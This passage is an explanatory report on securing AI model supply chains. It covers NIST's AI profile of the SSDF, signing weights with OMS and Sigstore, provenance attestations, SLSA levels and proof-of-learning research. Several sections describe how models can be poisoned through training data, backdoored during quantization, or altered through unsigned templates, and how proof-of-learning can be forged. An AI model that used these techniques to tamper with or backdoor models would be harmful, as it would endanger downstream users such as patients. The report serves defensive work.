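| Verifies and tests a model it has acquired | PW.4.4 | High |
| Gives recipients hashes or signatures | PS.2.1 | Medium |
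| Keeps and shares provenance records | PS.3.2 | Medium |
| Archives each release with its supporting data | PS.3.1 | Low |
| Considers a safer file format for models | PW.6.1 | Low |

Some High-priority tasks depend on lower-priority ones. Under PW.4.4 (High), a company that acquires a model should verify its integrity and provenance before using it. It can't do this unless the producer has supplied a hash or signature (Medium) and a record of how it made the model (Medium), so a High task for the company depends on work that the producer may reasonably have put off. RV.2.2 (High) includes deciding when to return to an earlier version of a model, which is only possible if the company has kept that version, as PS.3.1 (Low) recommends.

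The priority ratings are least helpful for file formats. A serialization format is the way a program writes a model to a file, and some formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider formats that reduce or eliminate this danger. The suggestion is the only item under PW.6.1, a Low-priority task that in the SSDF is about choosing compilers and similar tools. The rating applies to the whole task, so it may reflect how little compilers matter to model development rather than a judgement about file formats. Still, a company that works through the table from High to Low will reach safer formats near the end, after it has followed PW.7.2 (High) and scanned all its models for malware, some of which a safer format would have kept out from the start.

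### A worked example

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells software that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on old letters and ship it to hospitals, which will run it on their own servers. Under the profile, Larkfield is a system producer and arguably also a model producer, because fine-tuning counts as model development. The hospitals are acquirers.

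Larkfield starts by listing the threats (PW.1.1), including poisoned data, malicious code in the downloaded model and theft of the finished weights. It assigns the security work to named staff (PO.2.1). It considers using an existing model instead of training a new one (PW.4.1), and picks an existing model with 20 billion parameters.

Before using the model, Larkfield's engineers verify the publisher's signature, look into the model's origin, and scan and test the files (PW.4.4). If the publisher has issued no signature or hash, they can only scan and test the files. Larkfield would also like to send the publisher its security requirements (PO.1.3), but that task concerns suppliers of commercial components. A publisher that gives its weights away has no contract with Larkfield and little reason to reply.

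Next, the engineers set up training machines that are separate from the office network (PO.5.1) and start monitoring them (PO.5.3). Three hospitals supply 200,000 letters. Larkfield restricts access to the letters and watches for changes to them (PS.1.2). It also checks them for anything odd, such as the same sentence about a drug appearing in thousands of letters (PW.3.1). It records which hospital each letter came from, and notes that it doesn't know the origin of the data used to train the original model (PW.3.2). Finally, it adds some letters that contain hidden instructions, so that the model learns to ignore such instructions (PW.3.3).

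After training, Larkfield stores the fine-tuned weights separately from the letters and lets its engineers access them only through a service (PS.1.1 and PS.1.3). The weights need this protection because they may contain memorised details about patients. A thief who wanted only the model's general abilities could download the original, which is public.

PS.3.2 recommends that developers track the models they train on sensitive data, including health information, and decide whether to restrict each model to people who already have access to those data. If Larkfield applied that restriction strictly, no hospital could receive a model trained on another hospital's patient data, and the company would have nothing to sell. Larkfield could remove names and other identifying details before training and then argue that the remaining text is no longer sensitive. It could also decide not to restrict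 access, because PS.3.2 recommends only that developers make the decision.

The engineers then scan the finished model (PW.7.2) and test it, repeating the tests whenever they retrain it (PW.8.2). For the release, Larkfield signs the model and its documentation (PS.2.1), prepares a record of its components (PS.3.2), archives everything (PS.3.1) and ships the software with secure default settings (PW.9.1).

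Some months later, a hospital reports a letter that mentions a stranger's illness. Larkfield had told its customers how to report such problems (RV.1.1). Larkfield assesses the risk (RV.2.1) and decides whether the hospitals should stop using the model or go back to an earlier version, considering the cost of retraining (RV.2.2). The engineers search the stored letters to find the cause (RV.3.1).

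### The case for a flexible framework, and its limits

Larkfield could skip nearly all of this and still say it uses the profile, which is voluntary for private organisations. Booth and colleagues describe it as "not a checklist to follow, but rather a starting point", and they expect organisations to adapt, customise or omit items, including recommendations. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim to follow the profile unless the company also lists what it left out.

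The profile also has less practical detail than the SSDF. The SSDF gives examples for carrying out each task, and the draft of version 1.2 has ten for PO.5.1 alone. In 2024 NIST was only considering adding such examples to the profile, and Booth and colleagues referred readers to the SSDF's examples in the meantime. Those examples cover the 42 tasks that the two documents share, but the six new tasks have no examples in either document. Engineers therefore get the least practical help with data and weights, where they also benefit least from experience with ordinary software.

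Deployment is a more serious omission. A closed model's weights spend most of their useful life on the machines that answer customers' requests, but Booth and colleagues put the deployment and operation of AI systems outside the profile's scope. Their recommendation to minimise direct access still applies wherever a model runs, and under RV.1.1 developers should log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs. However, PS.1.3's advice to restrict access to weights by least privilege applies "during development", so a developer could follow it closely and still leave the copies on its serving machines less well protected. The hospitals in the example get no direct guidance on guarding their copies of Larkfield's model.

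There is still a good case for keeping a framework general. In the SSDF 1.2 draft, Booth and colleagues argue that high-level practices suit organisations of any size and sector, fit into existing ways of working, and don't depend on particular technologies or programming languages. They also point out that producers have different security needs, and these differ even more for AI models. An air-gapped environment might make sense for a laboratory training a model that can write exploits, but not for Larkfield, which starts from a model anyone can download. A single mandatory list would be too strict for some developers or too lax for others.

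Detailed rules would also become outdated. Booth and colleagues call AI development "still much more of an art than an exact science", and the models of July 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026. A fixed rule based on good practice at that time might now protect against the wrong attacks, while "risk-proportionate" still applies to stronger models without amendment.

This argument is more convincing about how to do a task than about how much protection is enough. Organisations are supposed to choose their tasks according to the threats "from the organization's perspective", weighing risk against cost and feasibility. That is reasonable for most software, because the company and its paying customers bear much of the damage from a flaw. But if someone steals a dual-use model and uses it to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on people who have no dealings with the developer.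 A company that weighs only its own costs and losses will therefore spend too little on preventing such thefts. More implementation examples wouldn't fix this, since they would only show engineers how to do what the company had already decided to pay for.

It is hard to tell how widely developers use the profile. NIST invites other organisations to submit their own adaptations of the SSDF on its web page *Secure Software Development Framework*, but as of April 2026 it knew of none. This is only weak evidence about use of the AI profile, because a company can follow it without publishing an adaptation.

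### The revoked order behind the profile

NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110 required it to develop a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. The agency held a workshop in January 2024 to gather suggestions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about six months after the profile came out.

The revocation did not withdraw the profile. NIST had already finished it, and the agency's general authority to issue security guidelines comes from a 2014 law on federal information security. However, Booth and colleagues define their first audience by reference to the revoked order, and no current order supports their definition of a dual-use foundation model. In January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the profile on its website as supporting the order, but that sentence was gone by April 2026.

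### The draft of SSDF 1.2

NIST is also revising the general framework. Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, called for an update covering the secure and reliable development and delivery of software. NIST published a draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. It planned to issue the final version by 31 March 2026 but missed that date. Its project page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

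The draft adds two practices. PO.6 covers continuous improvement. Its three tasks are to update development environments as new threats and tools appear, look for new ways to avoid errors, and improve how the organisation responds to vulnerabilities, which includes reviewing past decisions. PS.4 covers updates that don't break customers' systems. Its four tasks are to test every release thoroughly, release updates in stages, provide a way to return to the previous version, and keep the update delivery system reliable.

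Staged release suits AI models well because giving a new version to a few customers first can reveal problems that testing missed. One of the draft's examples, preventing unauthorised rollback to a version with a known flaw, is harder to apply. A company that serves a closed model can delete the old version from its servers, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't stop people who have already downloaded the flawed version from using it.

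Booth and colleagues left the six AI tasks out of the draft. Its PS.1 still covers only code, and it has no counterpart to PO.5.3. AI developers will therefore still need both the draft and the profile. The profile, which supplements version 1.1, has no advice on PO.6 or PS.4.

The numbering could also confuse people who use the profile and the SSDF together. NIST retired the number PW.3 when it moved a practice on third-party software into PW.4, but the profile reuses PW.3 for checking training data. Someone looking for examples on data provenance under PW.3.2 in the SSDF 1.2 draft will find only a note that the task has moved to PW.4.4, which covers verifying acquired software.

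### Control overlays and "Super Intelligence"

NIST has started a project that could make the profile more concrete by using overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. SP 800-53 is more specific than the SSDF, and many organisations already have procedures for implementing its controls and assessing whether they work. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting the relevant controls and modifying them or adding guidance. It can also fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

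NIST plans five overlays in this project. One is for organisations that adapt and use generative AI, such as a chatbot, and another is for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. Two cover AI agents, working alone or in groups. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the fifth, for AI developers, would map SP 800-53 controls to the model artifacts and practices in the profile and in the draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. A developer could then look up a recommendation such as least privilege for weights and find controls that an assessor knows how to check. If NIST also filled in the open values, the overlay could partly settle how much protection is enough.

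The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), according to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST changed the name because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

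Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order applies "superintelligence" (SI) to whatever US law already defines as AI. Researchers generally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, but NIST's "SI system" can be a program that recommends films. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so the profile keeps "AI" in its title and text. Anyone searching for federal guidance now has to try both terms.

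Despite the new name, NIST had not published a draft of the developer overlay by early December 2026. It had published a concept paper for the whole project and an annotated outline for predictive AI. Part of the developer overlay also depends on AI 800-1, which is unfinished.

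## Signing weights so that a recipient can detect changes

To use the signatures that the NIST profile recommends, a recipient needs to know which files each one covers, what format it follows and whose key should have made it. Google (2023) proposed a common method for models that uses Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a finished tool. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) made the tool's file format a standard, called OMS.

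### From a folder of files to one signature

A published model is usually a folder containing one or more files of weights, a configuration file that describes the network's design, and a tokenizer file with the rules for converting text into numbers. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the folder as a single block would mean processing the whole block again after any small edit. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes both problems. OMS avoids them by hashing each file and signing a list of the hashes.

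Hashing takes nearly all the time. To use several processor cores at once, the signing program can cut a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, by default 1 gigabyte each, and compute

*H*(file) = *H*( *H*(*C*₁) ‖ *H*(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ) )

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means placing one hash after another. A change in any chunk changes that chunk's hash and so the final hash too. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2,276 gigabytes of files for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, in about 32 minutes. Signing added 0.6 seconds. The speed of the disk was the main limit, so a faster hash function would have helped little.

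The program writes the path and hash of every file into a manifest, in a standard form so that the same files always produce the same bytes. It then signs the manifest and packages the result in three layers. The innermost layer is an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software, which lists the files and their hashes. The middle layer, a Dead Simple Signing Envelope, holds the statement and its signature together. The outer layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate. The publisher puts the resulting small file, normally named model.sig, next to the model. Signing does not change the model's own files, so the method works for any model format.

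The recipient's program first checks that the signature comes from the expected signer and that it matches the manifest. It then hashes each file on disk and compares the result with the manifest. The model passes only if everything matches. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds for verification, excluding the hashing.

### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

The simplest way to sign weights is with an ordinary key pair. The publisher keeps the secret key for years and gives everyone the public one. Recipients have to get the right public key from somewhere, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign models in the publisher's name until recipients stop trusting that key. A company certificate helps recipients get the right public key. A certificate authority checks who the company is and signs a statement that the key belongs to it, but the company still has to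 guard its secret key.

Sigstore does away with the long-lived key. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a typical signing:

1. The developer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves the login. An automated training job can use an identity of its own.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
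3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. It typically lasts 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry. The developer no longer needs the secret key.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but the bundle includes the time of the log entry, so the recipient can still check that the certificate was valid then.

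Rekor only adds entries to its log, which it arranges in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the recipient recomputes the root. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

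The log lets a publisher look for signatures in its name that it never made. An attacker can't give one victim a special version of a model with a signature that passes the check without leaving a public record. The design follows Certificate Transparency, a similar log for website certificates, which began after hackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this monitoring as protection against a rogue insider who releases models as if the company had signed them. However, the log only makes the insider's signing visible and doesn't prevent it, so a publisher that never looks at the log will miss it.

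| | Key pair | Company certificate | Sigstore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the publisher must guard | A secret key, for years | A secret key, for the life of the certificate | The account or system that logs in |
| How a recipient recognises the signer | Already has the right public key | Trusts the certificate authority | Knows which account and identity provider to expect |
| What a thief can do | Sign until recipients drop the key | Sign until recipients learn that the certificate is void | Sign until the owner regains the account, with every signature in the log |
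| Outside service needed for each signing | No | No | Yes |

OMS accepts all three. A company that trains models in secret might avoid the public log, since an entry would reveal that it had signed something and when. It can instead use its own keys or run a private copy of Sigstore.

Every option relies on an algorithm whose signatures nobody can forge, and Sigstore uses ECDSA P-256 by default. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms, so ECDSA may or may not be among them. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected and supported a faster move to them.

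### A model in three files

Suppose Larkfield's letter-drafting model consists of three files. A hospital downloads them along with model.sig and runs the check. The hashes below are made up and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| Tokenizer | b04a… | b04a… | Yes |
| Weights (40 gigabytes) | 3f92… | d85b… | No |

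If an attacker who controls the download server changes one byte of the weights but leaves model.sig alone, the signature on the manifest is still valid and still comes from Larkfield. But the hash of the changed weights doesn't match the hash in the manifest, so the hospital rejects the model.

The attacker could also write d85b… into the manifest. Now all three hashes match, but the signature check fails because Larkfield signed a different list. If the attacker signs the new manifest with his own Sigstore account, the signature is valid too, and only the check on the signer's identity fails. A hospital that accepted any valid signature would install the altered model.

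The attacker could also delete the signature file, model.sig. No check would fail because there would be no signature to check, so the hospital is safe only if its software refuses unsigned models.

Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2 with two billion parameters. The tester signed the model and verified it successfully, then deleted the configuration file and ran the verification again. The program stopped with the error "Signature mismatch".

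### When every check passes

Now suppose the tampering happened before Larkfield trained the model. Someone got into a hospital's records and put the wrong dose of a blood thinner into several thousand old letters. Larkfield's engineers missed the change, trained the model on the letters and signed it. The hospital's copy matches the manifest byte for byte and carries Larkfield's valid signature, but the model recommends a dangerous dose. The backdoored SolarWinds update would also have passed a signature check, because the attackers inserted the backdoor before the company signed the update.

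An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. If Larkfield replaces version 1 because it sometimes reveals patients' details, whoever controls the download server can keep offering version 1 with its original signature. Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". He proposes that the recipient state in advance which model and version it expects, or even the exact hash. He does not say how the recipient would learn that the version it expects is out of date.

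Other attacks target files that the signature doesn't cover. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and settings as ordinary code that anyone may edit later. A template is the text that a program wraps around each request before the model receives it, so changing it can change the model's answers without changing the weights. The remedy is to sign the whole release and verify it when the model runs. An OMS manifest can list every file in the folder, but it won't include a template that someone adds afterwards.

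### The argument for signing now

Meiklejohn and colleagues made the main academic case for signing in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. As evidence that open models urgently need protection, they cite more than a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, accounts that imitate well-known organisations, and 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. They think detecting tampering is more realistic than preventing it, because many such attacks rely on deceiving people or on problems that security experts have never solved.

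They also answer what they consider the most reasonable opposing view, which is that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. To deal with the changing tools, they propose that model hubs such as Hugging Face sign the models, so that nobody has to build signing into every training framework. In response to the concern about overhead, they report that their server took about 13 minutes to hash a 1-terabyte file, compared with 69 minutes to save it.

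The reply to the objection about cost is convincing. The case for urgency is weaker, because signing would not stop some of the listed attacks. Someone who uploads malware under their own name can also sign it. Signatures help more against impersonation, if users know who the signer should be.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a plan for adopting signing in stages. The coalition is an industry group, and people from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters edited the paper. They treat each signature as a claim by someone, in the form "as attested by identity A". The recipient decides whose claims to trust and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. The plan has three levels, which they call maturity levels:

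- At level 1, the publisher signs the model as a sealed package. A hospital can check that its copy is the one Larkfield released.
- At level 2, signatures link to one another. Larkfield's signature would point to the signed open-weight model that it started from, and the hospital could check both.
- At level 3, the publisher signs further facts, such as test scores or how it made the model, and the recipient's software enforces rules about them. The hospital could automatically refuse any model without a signed test result.

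The plan has no dates, and the OMS format was ready only for level 1 when it was released. The format has an optional section for extra facts, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed support for that section as still to come.

The coalition also overstates its case when it writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked hub altering a model. That is true only for recipients who verify every download, know the right signer and refuse unsigned files, and the hub could still send them an old signed version.

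### How many models carry a signature

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. The company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. It signs with its own long-lived key, and the catalog marks the models with a "Signed" badge. An NVIDIA security white paper says only that the company has "started" to sign models in the catalog and that complete coverage is an "eventual goal". The two accounts may refer to different sets of models or different dates.

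One of the signed models in the catalog is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Recipients check it with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published it, but they have to trust NVIDIA that the copy matches Meta's original. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the catalog's service. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model, and only users who had kept the real certificate from an earlier visit would notice.

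OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity and a short-lived Sigstore certificate, so uploaders don't have to do anything new. OpenSSF calls this an experiment and doesn't give the number of models signed.

Hugging Face offers an older method that lets publishers sign each change they upload with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found these signatures on fewer than 2% of models. No newer count seems to be public. If the share is still below 2%, at most about 40,000 of the site's roughly two million models are signed this way.

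Experience with other software repositories suggests that signing will stay rare if it is optional. Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, requires signatures. The Python Package Index made them optional, few authors used them, and many of the signatures could not be checked. The index dropped support for them in 2023.

### Recipients who do not verify

A signature has no effect until someone checks it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically compares checksums, which are simple fingerprints of the downloaded files, but by default it leaves users to verify the signature themselves.

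Large services start and stop copies of a model all day as demand changes, and each new copy may download the weights again. Kliukovkin studied this in KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models that he contributes to. When KServe fetches a model from ordinary cloud storage, nothing verifies the bytes that arrive. He proposed a check, which KServe's developers were still reviewing when he published his paper in July 2026.

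Hashing a model to detect changes need not slow its download much. Kliukovkin timed the download of a 140-gigabyte model with and without hashing. Hashing the data as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing them afterwards added 53% because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. These figures exclude the time needed to check signatures, which he has not yet measured.

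In the strict mode of Kliukovkin's design, the model doesn't start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. This is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature. The same attacker can still shut the service down by deleting it, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A milder mode, intended only for the changeover, starts the model anyway and displays a warning. He writes that this mode provides no integrity guarantee. Even the strict mode checks the files only once, before the model starts, so another program on the machine with access to them could alter them later.

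### Stolen signing identities

An attacker who steals a Sigstore key after its certificate expires can't use it. But one who steals the publisher's login or takes over the automated system that signs new models can get as many new certificates as he likes, and recipients will see valid signatures from the right identity.

Automatic signing by hubs could make it easier for an attacker to get a valid signature. Someone with a leaked Hugging Face token can't sign with a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere. But if a hub signs whatever a logged-in user uploads, as in the Kaggle prototype, a token that permits uploads might be enough. The hub also becomes a target, because it vouches for its users' identities and could sign in any of their names. The log would record each unauthorized signature, and a publisher that watched it could warn its users. Few small publishers are likely to watch it,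 so hubs would probably have to send them alerts.

### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Any change to the weights, even one that users want, breaks the match with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the weights again after every fine-tuning, compression or other alteration. This can require many signatures, since *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reports that some models in commercial use involve dozens of contributors.

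The problem is most visible with compressed models. People who run a model on their own computer usually download a quantized version, in which each weight has been rounded to about four bits. Often a third party did the rounding. The developer's signature covers the full weights, which the user never downloads. Whoever made the quantized version can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who planted a backdoor during the rounding can also produce a valid signature.

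A better check would be to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai checked whether an outsider could do this from the information published with 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed. The full weights and other inputs were available for 148, but not one recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings of the compression program. These details matter because a compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change which values the program stores.

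The two researchers then tried to reproduce the four-bit files from four collections. They could not match any of them using only the published information. Once they had worked out the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the precision at which the program had stored each part, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Fixing one compiler setting gave identical results on all the machines they tested and made the model's predictions only about 0.06% worse on a standard measure. That setting is not the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these files are made for.

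## Recording how a model was made

A model's history begins with the raw data and includes details such as compression settings. A developer can record this history in attestations, meaning signed statements about how it made something. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestations in which the signer states that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs.

### From raw data to release

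Suppose a company called Calder trained the open-weight model that Larkfield adapted for hospitals. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list facts that developers should record about training and release. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, gives sample records for data, weights and compression. Under these proposals, the attestations for Larkfield's model would look roughly like this:

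| Step | What the attestation contains | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Version and hash of each dataset, licences, number of documents, checks for poisoning | Calder's data-processing system |
| Pre-training | Hash of the data attestation, training code, software versions, settings such as batch size and random seed, type of chip, start and end times, hash of the weights | Calder's training platform |
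| Fine-tuning | Hash of Calder's weights, hash of the hospital letters, Larkfield's code and settings, hash of the new weights | Larkfield's training platform |
| Compression | Hashes of the weights before and after, method, hash of the compression program, rounding error in each layer | Whoever compresses the model |
| Release | File format, whether the files contain code, results of scans and tests, permissions the model needs | Larkfield's release system |

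In Sharif's design, each attestation contains the hash of the one before it. A hospital could start from the file it downloaded and follow the chain back to Calder's data, checking a signature at every step. The coalition advises developers to sign a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

A data attestation can be short even when the dataset is very large. In Sharif's scheme, the developer hashes every document, combines the hashes into a Merkle tree (the structure behind Sigstore's log) and signs only the root. If the corpus had 15 million documents, Calder could prove that it contained a given document by supplying about 24 hashes, without revealing the other documents. Calder could not use this tree to prove that a document was absent, which customers often want to know. The root also does not show that Calder trained on that corpus.

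The compression record can also miss an attack. Sharif suggests rejecting a compressed model if the rounding errors in any layer are unusually large. But in one attack he cites, the model looks harmless with its full weights and misbehaves once they are rounded. If the attacker prepared the full weights and someone else rounded them honestly, the errors would look normal.

Neither proposal is close to being a standard. Sharif's proposal is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Tan and colleagues explain how they would test their scheme but report no results.

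### SLSA's levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that signs it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for grading such systems. Google published it in 2021, based on its own internal controls, and soon gave it to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* sets four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the package, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Catches honest mistakes, but anyone can forge it |
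| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Prevents most tampering during the build |

The gap between L2 and L3 mattered in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI developer Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran their code with the project's permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache of reusable files, and the project's release build later loaded them. The altered files then took the build's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish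 the malicious packages.

Every package carried a valid attestation that correctly named TanStack's repository and build process. Several news reports described the attestations as L3, but the package registry's built-in system reaches only L2. An L3 service would have stopped one build from planting files in a cache that another build used, but it would not have fixed the careless permissions that let the attackers in.

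### Training as a build

Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) treats training as a software build, with the training code, framework and datasets as the sources and the model as the finished package. SLSA L1 is then easy to meet, since a training program can write out its settings and inputs when it finishes. L2 requires the training platform to generate and sign that record itself.

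L3 is much harder to reach. Ordinary builds are short and scripted, but engineers often train a model in a series of improvised steps across several systems. Many training libraries let them add data or code to a run already in progress. The specialised chips used for training are also hard to isolate the way build services isolate ordinary jobs.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and restart from the latest one. A checkpoint store that several jobs can write to has the same weakness as TanStack's cache, because an intruder in one job could alter a checkpoint and wait for the main run to reload it. To keep the record complete, the platform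 would have to hash each checkpoint when saving it, check the hash at each restart, and log every change engineers make during the run.

In 2024 Google was starting to sign provenance records for its own models. Each record tied a model to the service account that trained it, which identifies a program rather than a person. Google was also exploring whether it could reconstruct the list of training data from its existing logs of which programs had read which files. This is a sensible shortcut because the logs cover inputs that engineers add by hand, but they don't show which documents a filter later removed.

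Guo and Tomlinson say operators need to follow data from its arrival to its "ultimate influence on a model's weights" without slowing training. A log can identify the training step that used a document, but not what the model learned from it.

SLSA also assumes that users can trust whoever runs the build platform. A large AI company usually controls the platform that trains its models, so L3 would protect its customers from a rogue employee or an intruder but not from the company itself.

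### Why rebuilding and comparing rarely works

An independent group can check ordinary software without trusting the producer's platform by building the program from the same source on its own machines and comparing the result with the published file. SLSA recommends this as a complement to provenance. Liu and Tsai showed that it can also work for compression.

Pre-training is too expensive to repeat as a routine check, and a developer that keeps its data secret can't let outsiders try. A repeat run would probably not match the original exactly, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. If a chip adds 1 to 2,048, it rounds the result back to 2,048, and the same happens when it adds another 1. But if it adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050.

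The order of calculations can change, for instance, when a run continues on different machines after a breakdown. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres have moved to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats to save time and power, which makes each rounding coarser. Engineers can force a fixed order on identical hardware, but this usually slows the run.

A mismatch between two weight files therefore proves nothing. A checker could compare the models' behaviour instead, but would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger.

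### Research on proving how a model was trained

Researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves the weights *W* every *k* steps and records the settings and the order of the data. The verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next *k* steps and accepts them if the result *W*′ is close enough to the next saved copy:

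‖*W*′ₜ₊ₖ − *W*ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ *δ*

The tolerance *δ* allows for rounding errors, which accumulate little over a short interval. Repeating 1% of the intervals takes the verifier about 1% of the original computation. Storage is a heavier burden, since 1,000 copies of a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 petabytes. Spot checks can also miss falsified intervals. If a trainer falsified 1% of the intervals, a verifier who repeated 100 of them at random would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one.

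A forger can exploit the tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning*, made up intermediate weights and adjusted the training examples until training on them seemed to produce each set of weights from the one before. This took less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included some of the method's inventors, found forgeries that needed even less computation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

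Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded to such forgeries in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their method requires the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data. It also tests whether a saved copy of the model had just trained on the recorded data, since a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. These checks caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. A few poisoned examples among billions would be much harder to detect. The verifier also has to see the data and the saved weights, which the developer of a closed model would show only to someone it trusted.

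*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records how it rounded the close cases. An auditor with a different type of chip copies those rounding choices and gets exactly the same weights. This worked for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million, but the auditor has to repeat the training.

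A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the repetition and the disclosure. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one for training. The proof takes about 130 milliseconds to check, but producing it takes 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, so a run of 100,000 steps would need almost three years. The largest language models have about 100,000 times as many parameters.

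Even a perfect proof, like a signature, would still be valid if someone had poisoned the data beforehand.

### Bills of materials for AI

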